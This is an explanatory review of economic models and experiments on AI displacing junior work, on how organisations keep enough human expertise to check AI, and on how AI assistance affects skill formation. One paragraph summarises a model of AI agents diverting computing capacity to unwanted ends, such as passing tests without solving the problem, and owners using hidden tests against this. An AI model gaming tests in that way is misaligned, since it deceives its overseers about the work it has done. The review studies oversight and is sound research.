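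The result also reverses if AI saves experts enough supervision time. A partner who needs fewer juniors on each case may take on so many more cases that they work with more juniors in total. Technologies that create new tasks for novices also raise growth in the model. Ide thinks the evidence so far favours displacement, because junior employment has fallen in firms that adopt AI, but this evidence does not show where those juniors went instead. There is better evidence that a first job matters. Academic economists who started at higher-ranked institutions because the job market happened to be strong that year remained more productive throughout their careers. This finding comes from a different profession and a different kind of shock, but it supports the claim that a worse first placement leads to lower skill later.

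### Economies that can settle in two places

Giving every trainee a loan would remove the market failure in Ide's model, but not the one that Afrouzi and colleagues describe, which involves many firms and workers at once.

In the model, people start as workers, learn by doing tasks and become managers once they have learned enough. The more tasks an industry leaves to workers, the faster everyone in it learns. Firms use AI to replace workers on existing tasks and to help managers create new ones, such as those that come with a new product. Cheaper AI therefore removes some of the tasks that people learn from and adds others.

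What workers learn is useful throughout the industry. Each firm is too small to affect how skilled the industry's future managers will be, so it ignores their skill when deciding how much to automate. A worker could offer to accept lower pay in return for more practice, but one worker's offer would not change how a firm organises production. That would take an agreement among many workers and firms. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a pecuniary externality, meaning that automation decisions affect other people through market wages.

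If people can learn a lot on the job, the same economy may settle in either of two stable states. In one, workers' wages are low compared with the price of AI, so firms leave many tasks to people. People learn quickly and later become skilled managers, who create more tasks for the next workers to learn from. In the other, workers' wages are higher, firms automate more, and people learn little or nothing. Total output and the lifetime welfare of someone starting work are higher in the first state. Firms' profits are about the same in both, because in the second state the gains from more automation roughly offset the losses from having fewer tasks. Firms' owners therefore have little reason to want to leave the second state.

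When AI becomes cheaper, learning speeds up in the high-learning state, because managers can create more new work, but falls towards zero in the low-learning state, where automation has the larger effect. Afrouzi and colleagues call the end point of this decline a human-capital trap, in which AI does all the entry-level work, nobody learns, and cheap AI fails to bring broad gains in productivity. The economy cannot move from one state to the other in small steps.

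The best policy in their model taxes the profits firms make by automating existing tasks and subsidizes spending on new tasks at the same rate. At a rate of 10%, a firm that earned 100 from automation would pay 10, and one that spent 100 on developing new work for people would receive 10. The rates match because both mistakes come from firms ignoring the value of the learning they create or destroy. The correct rate equals the gap between what an extra bit of learning is worth to society and what it is worth to those making the decisions, and it is highest when the economy is closest to the trap. A general tax on AI could backfire by making it more expensive to create new tasks.

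This would be difficult to apply. A law firm may use one AI subscription both to replace its associates' contract review and to offer a service it could not offer before, and a tax office would have to separate the profits from each. A government also cannot use the model to determine which of the two states its economy is in. If people learn less from their tasks than assumed, there is only one state and the trap disappears.

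### Hiring freezes that end

Firms may also stop hiring juniors for a while and then start again. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed amount of work between juniors and more productive seniors. In each period, some juniors learn enough to become seniors, and some workers at both levels leave.

In the long run, the number of new seniors has to equal the number who leave. This fixes the ratio of juniors to seniors at

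d_h / ((1 − d_l) q)

where d_h and d_l are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave in each period and q is a junior's chance of learning enough to be promoted. Productivity does not appear in the formula. If AI makes people more productive, firms need fewer of them for the same work and freeze junior hiring, but the old ratio eventually returns. If AI helps juniors learn faster, the ratio falls for good. With 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leaving and a 5% chance of promotion, for example, there are 2.5 juniors per senior. If the chance rises to 20%, there are only about 0.6.

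The return to the old ratio may be uneven. A hiring freeze leads to a shortage of seniors, so firms hire many juniors, which later produces too many seniors and another freeze. People who enter during a freeze have fewer chances to work and learn, while those who come after them benefit from the shortage. All of this can happen without a market failure. A fall in junior hiring could therefore be the start of a collapse, the low point of a cycle or a sign that firms now need fewer juniors to produce the same number of experts.

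### Whether expertise is a commons

Lawyers and programmers who write about the problem without a mathematical model often call it a tragedy of the commons, in which herders sharing a pasture each add animals until the grass is gone. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) applies the idea to professional expertise. Firms once hired juniors because they needed junior work done, and the next generation of experts was a by-product. Once AI does that work, each firm saves money by hiring no juniors and plans to recruit experts whom others have trained. Lovett predicts that this will deplete whole professions, but acknowledges that nobody has observed it yet. If firms began cutting entry-level jobs in 2023, Lovett would expect the shortage of experienced people to appear between 2030 and 2045.

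The prediction applies only where AI does the tasks that beginners used to learn from, the same things are hard to learn outside a job, and firms share a pool of experts that none can keep the others from using and that shrinks if they stop hiring beginners. Lovett also assumes that AI will still need human oversight in work where errors matter.

Insurance underwriting seems to meet the requirement about beginners' tasks, because models now score the routine applications. Software does too, at least at companies such as Google where AI writes most new code. Even so, beginners who no longer do these tasks need not miss out on the skills they taught. Lovett accepts that people may still learn if they attempt a problem themselves before seeing the AI's answer and then have to justify their decision. Lovett cites a study in which doctors who worked actively with AI made more accurate diagnoses.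 That is encouraging, but it does not show how well the doctors could diagnose without AI.

The difficulty of learning elsewhere varies more. Regulators require doctors to complete long periods of supervised training, and simulation can teach some medical skills. Programmers can practise on their own projects, although these rarely have the history and odd dependencies of a large company's code. Underwriters probably have the fewest alternatives, because insurers own the files and the records of which risks turned out badly. Lovett's evidence that workplaces matter more than classrooms is weak on this point. It includes a review that found career and technical education helped people get jobs but had no measurable effect on their long-term earnings. Earnings are a poor measure of judgment, and most of those programmes do not prepare people for work like a senior lawyer's.

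Expertise fits the idea of a shared pool least well. Herders use a common pasture for free, but an insurer that wants an experienced underwriter has to offer more than other insurers do. Lovett relies on the claim that Becker expected firms to underinvest in general training, which is the same misreading as Silicon Continent's. Lovett also treats wage compression only as a reason some training happens despite the problem. But a firm gains from hiring another firm's trainee only when wages are compressed, so that the trainee's pay is less than their skills are worth.

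When one firm hires an expert from another, the total number of experts stays the same. The profession shrinks only because nobody replaces the experts who retire, so a rule against poaching would preserve expertise only if it made firms train more people.

Some benefits of expertise do resemble a commons. A profession with many capable people can supply regulators, expert witnesses and emergency help. Firms benefit from these people without employing them, so the salaries they offer don't reflect that benefit. Lovett expects the most trouble in software, financial analysis and legal research, where AI can do much of the junior work and there is less regulation than in medicine. That is a reasonable ranking of how much learning AI displaces, but where employers will fail to replace that learning depends on pay, turnover and whether beginners can afford to contribute to the cost of training.

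### Assumptions that decide the answer

Whether firms train enough experts depends as much on how people learn as on who pays. In each of these models, people become experts by working, so AI that takes over the work also removes the learning, unless it creates other tasks or makes learning faster. If an AI tutor could cut the cost of training in the worked example from 20 to 15, the firm would break even without any junior work. Good simulations could do the same. Experiments would have to show whether such substitutes teach judgment, because the models only assume an answer.

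The models differ in how much it would help if trainees could pay for their training. If trainees could borrow and trust that they would get the training they paid for, the firm in the worked example would charge them 5 and keep training them. Garicano and Rayo's novice could buy the expert's knowledge outright, and Ide's novices could pay enough to win places with the best mentors that would otherwise go to machines. The externality in Afrouzi and colleagues' model would remain. A government that sees training disappear therefore needs to know whether individual trainees are short of money or a whole industry has settled into teaching too little, because student loans would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

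How much experts will be worth is also uncertain. AI has quickly improved the work that less skilled people can produce in programming and many kinds of analysis. If it also allows an experienced person to direct far more work, employers have a stronger reason to train, as in the third row of the first table. If AI becomes good enough to both do and check the expert's work, training should fall, and a subsidy would fund training in skills that are no longer needed.

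Even then, these models, like Moen and Rosén's, leave out the harm that experts prevent outside the firm. In the last row of that table, training costs 20 and raises output by only 16, so stopping the training looks right. If each trained underwriter also saved policyholders 10 in losses, training would be worth 6 more than it cost. But neither the insurer nor the trainee would pay for it, however easily the trainee could borrow.

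## Models of how much checking ability an organisation keeps

An employer has a reason to train overseers only if it expects to need them. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert trains a novice because the novice's work is profitable during the training, but an employer also has to consider what it would lose if its staff could no longer find errors. That loss depends largely on how good its automated checks are and on who bears the losses from the errors they miss.

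### Why a better checker makes skill less valuable

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for one kind of error, such as a security flaw in a change to software. Even an untrained person would notice a few. The staff's skill and an automated checker each add further evidence, and the model measures both on the same scale so that it can add them together. If staff wrongly reject 5% of sound work, the share of errors they catch is

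Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

K is the staff's skill, G is what the checker contributes, and 0.25 is what an untrained person would notice. Φ is the standard function that turns a score on a bell curve into a probability. With no skill and no checker, people catch about 13% of errors.

Extra evidence usually helps less when there is already plenty. The table below applies the formula to an organisation that raises its skill from 2 units to 3, with no checker or with one of the three checkers that Gan and Gan compare.

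| Checker | Errors caught with skill of 2 | Errors caught with skill of 3 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 |
| Weakest (G = 2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Intermediate (G = 6.25) | 89.8% | 92.5% | 2.7 |
| Strongest (G = 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

The extra unit of skill catches 12 more errors in every 100 when there is no checker, but only about one more in every 1,000 when the strongest checker is running. An organisation that buys skill only while the next unit is worth its cost will therefore buy less once it has a better checker.

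Skill also fades. In Gan and Gan's simulation, staff lose 15% of it each period, so next period's skill is

K′ = 0.85K + u

where u is what practice and training add. Holding skill at 5 means adding 0.75 every period. The organisation can have staff do some of the routine work by hand, which gives up the speed of AI, or it can pay for separate training. It chooses whatever minimises the cost of upkeep plus the harm from missed errors, and it knows that skill will fade. The next table gives the results after the checker has worked for a long time without a failure.

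| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Errors caught while checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are outputs of a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose to illustrate the mechanism. Nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

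With the strongest checker, the organisation gives up all routine practice and keeps only a little training, because the first small amount of training is cheaper than practice. The organisation catches almost everything while the checker works, but when the checker fails, its staff do only slightly better than untrained people. An observational study of colonoscopy found that doctors working without AI detected less after AI came into use, but could not establish that they had lost skill.

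An organisation that improves its checker may sometimes want more skilled staff. If the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (under about 2.3%), most errors escape, and more evidence from either the checker or the staff can make further evidence more useful. Some tools also need an expert to interpret what they find.

### When the checker fails

An organisation that catches only 21.5% of errors at the start of an outage may still have made a sound choice. In the simulation, it pays for all the harm its errors cause, and its total cost per period is 0.70 with the strongest checker and 1.84 with the weakest. Over a long run of working periods and outages, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. It does worse with the strongest checker only during outages, when it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% with the weakest.

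A regulator might still require the organisation to keep enough skill to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed. This would raise the organisation's costs by about 15% with the strongest checker and not at all with the other two. The organisation could meet the requirement without this increase by accepting more false alarms during an outage. In the strongest-checker case, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill. An insurer would then send many more sound applications back for a second look. An organisation that can stop work until the checker returns may need no reserve of skill.

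The simulation assumes that errors do not cluster in outages, but the guarantee is worth more if they do. An update that breaks the checker may also introduce new errors, and an attacker can wait for an outage. Just after the strongest checker fails, the organisation misses 78.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% on average. The simulation also assumes that the checker is down for a fifth of all periods, with outages lasting about eight periods on average. Many commercial services fail much less often. Rarer failures would normally give an organisation even less reason to pay for reserve skill, and leave it weaker when a failure did occur.

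Staff in the simulation start to recover as soon as the checker fails, because new training takes effect in the next period. Training a reviewer may take much longer than that. Gan and Gan work through a case in which the organisation needs a skill of 1, staff lose 10% each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If the organisation starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it has to start with

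1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

so it needs 37% more skill than the task requires. If training took ten periods, it would need to start with about 2.6. The buffer can be smaller if staff regain skill by checking manually during the outage, or if trainees already in the pipeline will qualify before it ends. An employer that has stopped taking on juniors has no such trainees, so it needs more experienced staff in reserve just as it is giving up its usual way of producing them.

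The decline may also be hard to notice. A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones would measure the intermediate organisation's skill with a standard error of about 0.8, while one period without practice or training would lower that skill by only 0.37. Managers who relied on a single yearly test of that size could miss several periods of decline. Gan and Gan recommend more cases, longer gaps between tests or pooling the results of many people.

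### Replacing the practice that AI removes

Gan and Gan's organisation replaces lost practice whenever it is worth the money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe what happens to a whole economy if nobody does. In their model, the stock of expertise S changes at the rate

δ E^γ (M + σP)^(1 − γ) − λS

E is time spent in education, M is time on routine work, and P is time on simulated practice. σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well simulated practice substitutes for real work. γ is the importance of theory in the field, λ is how fast expertise fades, and δ sets the scale.

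The model multiplies education by practice, so education alone produces no experts. If AI takes over 80% of the routine work and nothing replaces it as practice, the flow of new expertise falls by 68% in a field that depends mostly on practice (γ = 0.3) and by 38% in one that depends mostly on theory (γ = 0.7). The stock of expertise eventually falls by the same proportion as the flow. In this model, a profession learned through cases, such as underwriting, would lose more expertise than theoretical physics.

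Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a California state senator's town hall, Wu (2026) warns that this gap will eventually leave no one able to check the machines.

The equation shows how much practice somebody would have to replace, but not why employers would fail to replace it. Catalini and colleagues assume that people do less routine work as AI spreads, and they hold simulated practice fixed when they derive the decline. They expect AI to generate realistic practice that teaches faster than ordinary jobs do. But they argue that simulation can bring people only up to the current frontier of knowledge, because AI could automate any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. That limit matters less than it may seem, because a simulation can be far from perfect and still teach a junior what to look for.

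A loss of expertise also has an uncertain effect on the price of checking. Catalini and colleagues write the cost of checking a task as

w t / S

where w is the expert's pay and t is how long it takes for a mistake to show. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reports some mistakes in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to reveal itself. Experienced people can anticipate problems sooner, so if pay stays the same, a fall in S makes checking more expensive and firms check less. In another part of the paper, however, pay rises faster than expertise. If pay grows with expertise to the power of 1.5, for example, doubling an expert's experience multiplies their pay by 2.8 and raises the cost of each check by 41%. Less experienced reviewers would then be the cheaper ones. The missing junior loop raises the cost of checking only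 if pay rises more slowly than skill, which is also the condition under which firms have a reason to pay for general training.

Catalini and colleagues identify another reason for an employer to hesitate to train overseers, which they call the "codifier's curse". When a senior lawyer corrects an AI-written contract, the correction becomes data for training the next system. An expert gains little by withholding such data, because someone else will sell similar knowledge. As AI learns from these experts, an employer has less time to recover the cost of training a new overseer. For example, ten years of training is a poor investment if AI will learn the same judgment from today's experts in five.

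### Staff who can leave

In Gan and Gan's model, departures are just another way an organisation loses skill. Singh and colleagues examine how the possibility that workers will leave changes a firm's decision to build their skill. In their model, the firm decides how much work to give to a worker who is less productive than the AI. Giving the worker more lowers output today but maintains the worker's skill, which the firm needs when the AI fails.

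In this model, people are useful only when the AI fails. So if workers cannot leave, the firm's decision depends on how often the AI will fail, and better future output makes no difference. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, people add evidence even while the checker works, so a more accurate checker makes their skill less valuable even if the checker fails just as often.

More reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because workers get fewer chances to do the job unaided. To stop their skill from declining, the firm has to route this share of the work through them:

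γ / (φπ + γ)

π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast workers learn. In the paper's illustrations γ is often 0.3 and φ 0.5. With those values, the share rises from 63% when the AI fails 35% of the time to 92% when it fails 5% of the time. Maintaining a fallback takes more and more of the working day as the firm needs it less.

Suppose two identical firms pay the same wages and workers can move between them. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, each firm builds less skill than a firm whose workers cannot leave, as Pigou feared. If workers care a great deal, firms can attract them by offering work that builds skill. In the model's final period, a firm whose workers could not leave would let the AI do everything, because it would not need the workers later. Competing firms may still give workers some of the work, because the skill will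 be useful to the workers afterwards. Singh and colleagues prove that mobility reduces investment in the first period when workers respond weakly, but they show only by example that mobility can increase that investment when workers respond strongly.

However, competition for staff may do little for beginners. A firm whose workers cannot leave puts most effort into training the least skilled, since they have the most to learn and can easily be brought up to an adequate level. Firms that compete for workers favour those just below the AI's level, because giving them work the AI could do reduces output only slightly and additional skill raises their future pay the most. A company might give its good engineers plenty of demanding work to keep them, while giving a new graduate's tasks to AI.

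The two firms can also settle into different roles. In one numerical example, one firm trains fully and the other does not train at all, but the one that does not train earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465) because of the same poaching externality. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the example does not describe firms with dependable AI.

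### When other people bear the harm

An organisation that pays for only part of the damage from its errors has less reason to maintain skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57, compared with 2.46 for one that bears all of it. At the start of an outage, the first catches 23% of errors and the second 50%. Their formula implies that the two catch about 84% and 91% while the checker works, so customers would have trouble telling them apart in ordinary times. In the simulation, an organisation that bears less than about 3% of the harm never invests in skill.

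Catalini and colleagues describe the cost to outsiders for a whole economy. The amount of harmful AI work that gets through is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

L is the amount of AI work, s is the share that people can afford to check, and τ measures how closely the AI does what people intended. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI produces 100 units of work, people check 60, and 10% of the unchecked work is harmful, so 4 harmful units get through. If output doubles while the AI gets no worse and people still check only 60 units, 140 go unchecked and 14 harmful units get through, more than three times as many.

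Much of this damage is hard to see at first. Code can pass every test and still contain a vulnerability that someone exploits a year later. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports that Catalini compares the accumulating risk to technical debt, the work that a software team puts off when it takes a shortcut. The comparison leaves out the main economic problem, which is that the harm from skipped checks may fall on a company's customers, whereas a team usually has to deal with its own technical debt.

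In Catalini and colleagues' model, each firm adds checking until the cost of a little more equals the harm it would prevent to the firm itself. If a firm bears 30% of the harm from its errors, it counts only 30% of the benefit of checking. Firms therefore check too little whenever they bear less than all the harm from their errors. Checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use, which gives each firm a reason to wait for others to do it. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to find work mainly where errors are expensive for the firm that makes them, as in health care, finance and defence.

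Wu's slides recommend making firms pay for their errors, along with public funding for shared tests and supervised apprenticeships in checking. Liability would increase demand for whatever reduces errors most cheaply, which may be better software rather than more overseers. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the strongest checker already pays for all the harm it causes and still keeps almost no skill. A government that wants people to be able to take over during an outage would need to require that ability directly, for example by setting minimum levels of practice.

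Firms can also spend too much on checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to things the owners do not want, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make diversion less rewarding for the agents. When deciding how much to spend, each owner assumes that wages will stay the same. But when all firms check more, their AI does more useful work, they compete harder for staff, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly reverses the improvement in the agents' behaviour, so each owner overestimates the benefit of checking. If diversion harms nobody else, a small cut in checking by all firms would leave people better off.

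Pinter then adds a shared risk, in which more diversion makes a loss to the whole economy more likely. Checking now has a benefit that owners ignore, which may or may not outweigh its effect on wages. Pinter's only figures for the size of the risk come from asking four language models, so they cannot settle which effect is larger. Welfare in the model does rise if firms, starting from the owners' own choices, move a little of their spending from AI capacity to checking. Firms may have too much AI for the amount of checking they do, even when adding checks alone would not be worth the cost.

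Pinter's model is a useful correction to the claim that markets always provide too little checking, but it has limited bearing on training. Firms in the model buy checking as a service, so they have no expertise that fades and no beginners to train. Workers are all alike, and the shared loss reduces everyone's income rather than hurting particular customers. Catalini and colleagues' account better fits the insurer whose policyholders bear most of the loss from a bad decision. The wage effect would have to be very large to make that insurer check too much.

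### Whether AI can check AI

In some fields, people hardly need to check AI's work. A proof-checking program, for example, can confirm that each step of a mathematical proof follows. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification", because people can rely on the answer without understanding how the AI found it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but that is usually much less work than checking a long proof. If a field needs fewer overseers for this reason, training fewer of them is not underinvestment.

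Software allows some checks of this kind, but tests leave out many important requirements. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), people still verify the output of AI coding agents in tedious, manual ways, and automated tests may not suit the task or the user's expertise. The paper proposes that agents supply material that makes checking easier. An agent that builds a data-processing system, for example, could summarise how it handled missing values. One overseer could then check more work, but only if they know why missing values matter.

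There is often no mechanical test for an insurance decision or a legal strategy, so the main alternative to a human checker is another AI system. It is cheap, but it may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Catalini and colleagues include a penalty for this in their model, which makes AI drift further from what people want when another AI does the checking. They assume the penalty is large but do not measure it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model checking its own work cannot find errors it makes consistently. This is persuasive when a model only rereads its answer, but less so when a different model does the checking or when the checker can run the code and look up the original documents. The research the paper cites on self-checking dates from 2022 to 2024, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

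How useful a second checker is depends on how many of the first checker's misses it catches. Suppose an AI checker misses 10 of every 100 errors, and an organisation can add either a second AI that also misses 10% or a person who catches half of what the first AI misses. With the person, 5 errors get through. With the second AI, 1 gets through if the two AIs' mistakes are unrelated, but 8 get through if it misses 8 of the same 10. The second AI is equally accurate overall in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether the person would be more useful. An organisation can find out by planting errors and comparing what each checker misses.

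People can share blind spots with AI too. A reviewer may defer to the checker's verdict, or both may rely on the same faulty reference document. Adding K and G, as Gan and Gan do, would then overstate how much the two catch together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, concludes that somebody has to establish how reliable human oversight is. Otherwise, a person's approval can make an untested result look verified. The survey also describes a large study in which an AI narrowed a person's options to a reliable shortlist, and the two together did better than either alone. This suggests that some overseers will be worth employing even where AI checks better than they do, if they add something the AI lacks.

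*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* argues that people would remain necessary even if AI checked its work perfectly, because high-stakes work needs someone who understands it and accepts responsibility for it. But a company can accept financial responsibility without having an expert read every file. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do this by selling AI work with a guarantee. An insurer might need a few specialists to judge which kinds of decision it can safely guarantee, rather than an underwriter to approve each one.

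Those specialists would be hard to replace. To find out whether an AI checker still works, an organisation needs to test it on cases with known answers. In fields without mechanical tests, it needs people with good enough judgment to supply those answers. The organisation would need far fewer overseers than if people checked every file, but each would have to be at least as skilled.

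## Experiments and clinical studies of skill under AI assistance

The models in the last two sections assume that people learn by doing the work. Many juniors now do it with AI, and experiments can test whether they still learn to judge it.

Performance with AI is a poor guide to what a junior has learned, because only a test without AI can separate the junior's skill from the AI's contribution. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, adds that the result of such a test depends on the comparison group. Juniors who practise with AI may learn less than juniors who do the same work by hand, but more than people who get no practice. An employer deciding how its juniors should work needs the comparison with work by hand. If it would otherwise hire no juniors, the comparison with no practice matters more, but most experiments omit it.

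Failing to acquire a skill is also different from losing one. Most of the experiments with programmers and students look at people learning something new, while the best-known clinical study looks at doctors with decades of experience.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the experiment closest to a code reviewer's job. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about in advance.

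The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which asked people to find an error in code and work out its cause. The engineers without AI ran into more errors while using Trio, and Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, says they probably learned to debug by fixing them.

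Scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

| How the engineer used AI | Engineers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or verify code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
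| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve engineers in the top three rows scored about 33% on average, and the twelve in the bottom three about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. This is encouraging for employers, but the engineers chose how they worked, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. The groups are also very small. The lowest scores are still worrying because they came from people who had AI check their code, which is how many organisations want their staff to work.

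Anthropic notes that the engineers who had AI write the code and then asked follow-up questions about it otherwise worked almost exactly like those who simply delegated. Those who asked questions scored 86%, compared with 39% for those who delegated. A manager would struggle to tell from the finished work which engineers had asked questions.

In the experiment, people who built something with AI understood it less well a few minutes later than people who built it without AI. The experiment did not test whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of using Trio, and none of them lost a skill they already had.

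An older experiment found no such harm. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) gave some beginners access to Codex, an early AI code generator. With Codex, they wrote code faster and with fewer errors. They did as well as the others on an immediate test without it and slightly better a week later, though the later difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that they also had to modify code by hand during the training, so they could not leave all of the practice to the AI. Codex was also far less capable than current assistants, which can modify code too.

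*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and examined their practice records for a pattern it treats as a sign of AI use. Among ordinary users, a stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill. This was not true of users who had also qualified for elite contests, and some of the newer qualifiers who moved further towards the pattern did better in contests that ban AI. The paper's explanation is that such contests select people who use AI alongside practice rather than instead of it. The records are observational, so talent could explain part of this. Still, the result suggests that employers could use unaided tests to tell apart juniors whose AI-assisted output looks the same.

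### A tutor that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest classroom experiment, which took place in a Turkish high school with nearly a thousand students. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. A third set had a version with safeguards. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer.

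The averages below follow from the estimates in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chat | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor with safeguards | 65% | 32% |

Students who used the ordinary chat scored about 48% higher in practice than those with textbooks, but 17% lower in the exam. The tutor with safeguards more than doubled practice scores and prevented the drop in exam scores, but it did not measurably improve them.

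Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from students asking the ordinary chat for solutions and skipping the thinking. The chat gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so students might also have learned its mistakes, but they did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning most often went wrong.

The practice scores also give some evidence about how well students checked the chat's answers. The chat raised scores by about 36 percentage points on problems it always got right. The estimates imply that it gave no gain on problems where its reasoning was wrong about four times in five. On problems it nearly always got wrong, students who used it seem to have done somewhat worse than students who had no AI. If they had reliably spotted the bad answers and fallen back on their own work, they would have lost some time but kept most of the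 marks they could earn without help.

Students with the ordinary chat did not realize it had hurt their exam performance, and those with the safeguarded tutor wrongly believed they had done better. This matters for who pays for training, because trainees who cannot tell whether a job will teach them much have no reason to accept lower pay in exchange for learning.

The safeguarded tutor would also be hard to reproduce at work because it depended on teachers who already knew the answer to every problem. A law firm could build a similar tutor from old cases, but nobody has a model solution for a new contract.

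### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited American adults online for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* and gave them a series of fraction problems to work through with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The assistant had the correct solutions, so wrong answers from AI cannot explain the results.

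In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and AI helped weak participants reach that threshold. They excluded about 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, mostly for this reason or for failing an attention check. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, tested everyone's ability beforehand and removed the imbalance. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. It was still statistically significant, but the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often they skipped problems.

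Most people in the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. As with Shen and Tamkin's engineers, people chose how to use the assistant, so part of this difference may reflect existing differences between those who asked for answers and those who didn't.

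These adults probably did not forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. They had less practice than the other group just before the test, and some may have been less willing to try once the help was gone. Their pay also did not depend on correct answers. An underwriter whose name is on the decision has more reason to persist, so the size of the effect may be different in professional work.

Other short experiments are more favourable to AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that part of the gain from AI persisted in a follow-up task without it. The improvement was modest and appeared especially among people with less education, with no sign of harm in either education group. Trattner describes a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but made them neither better nor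 worse afterwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

Nearly all of these tests took place within minutes of the practice. Evidence on longer periods is weaker. Trattner cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The study was observational, so its estimate relies on comparing students who adopted AI at different times and assuming that their scores would otherwise have followed similar trends.

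### Experienced doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who were already skilled at colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and from then on used it on some days but not others.

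The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

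But other things changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which was about as long. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and even the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients.

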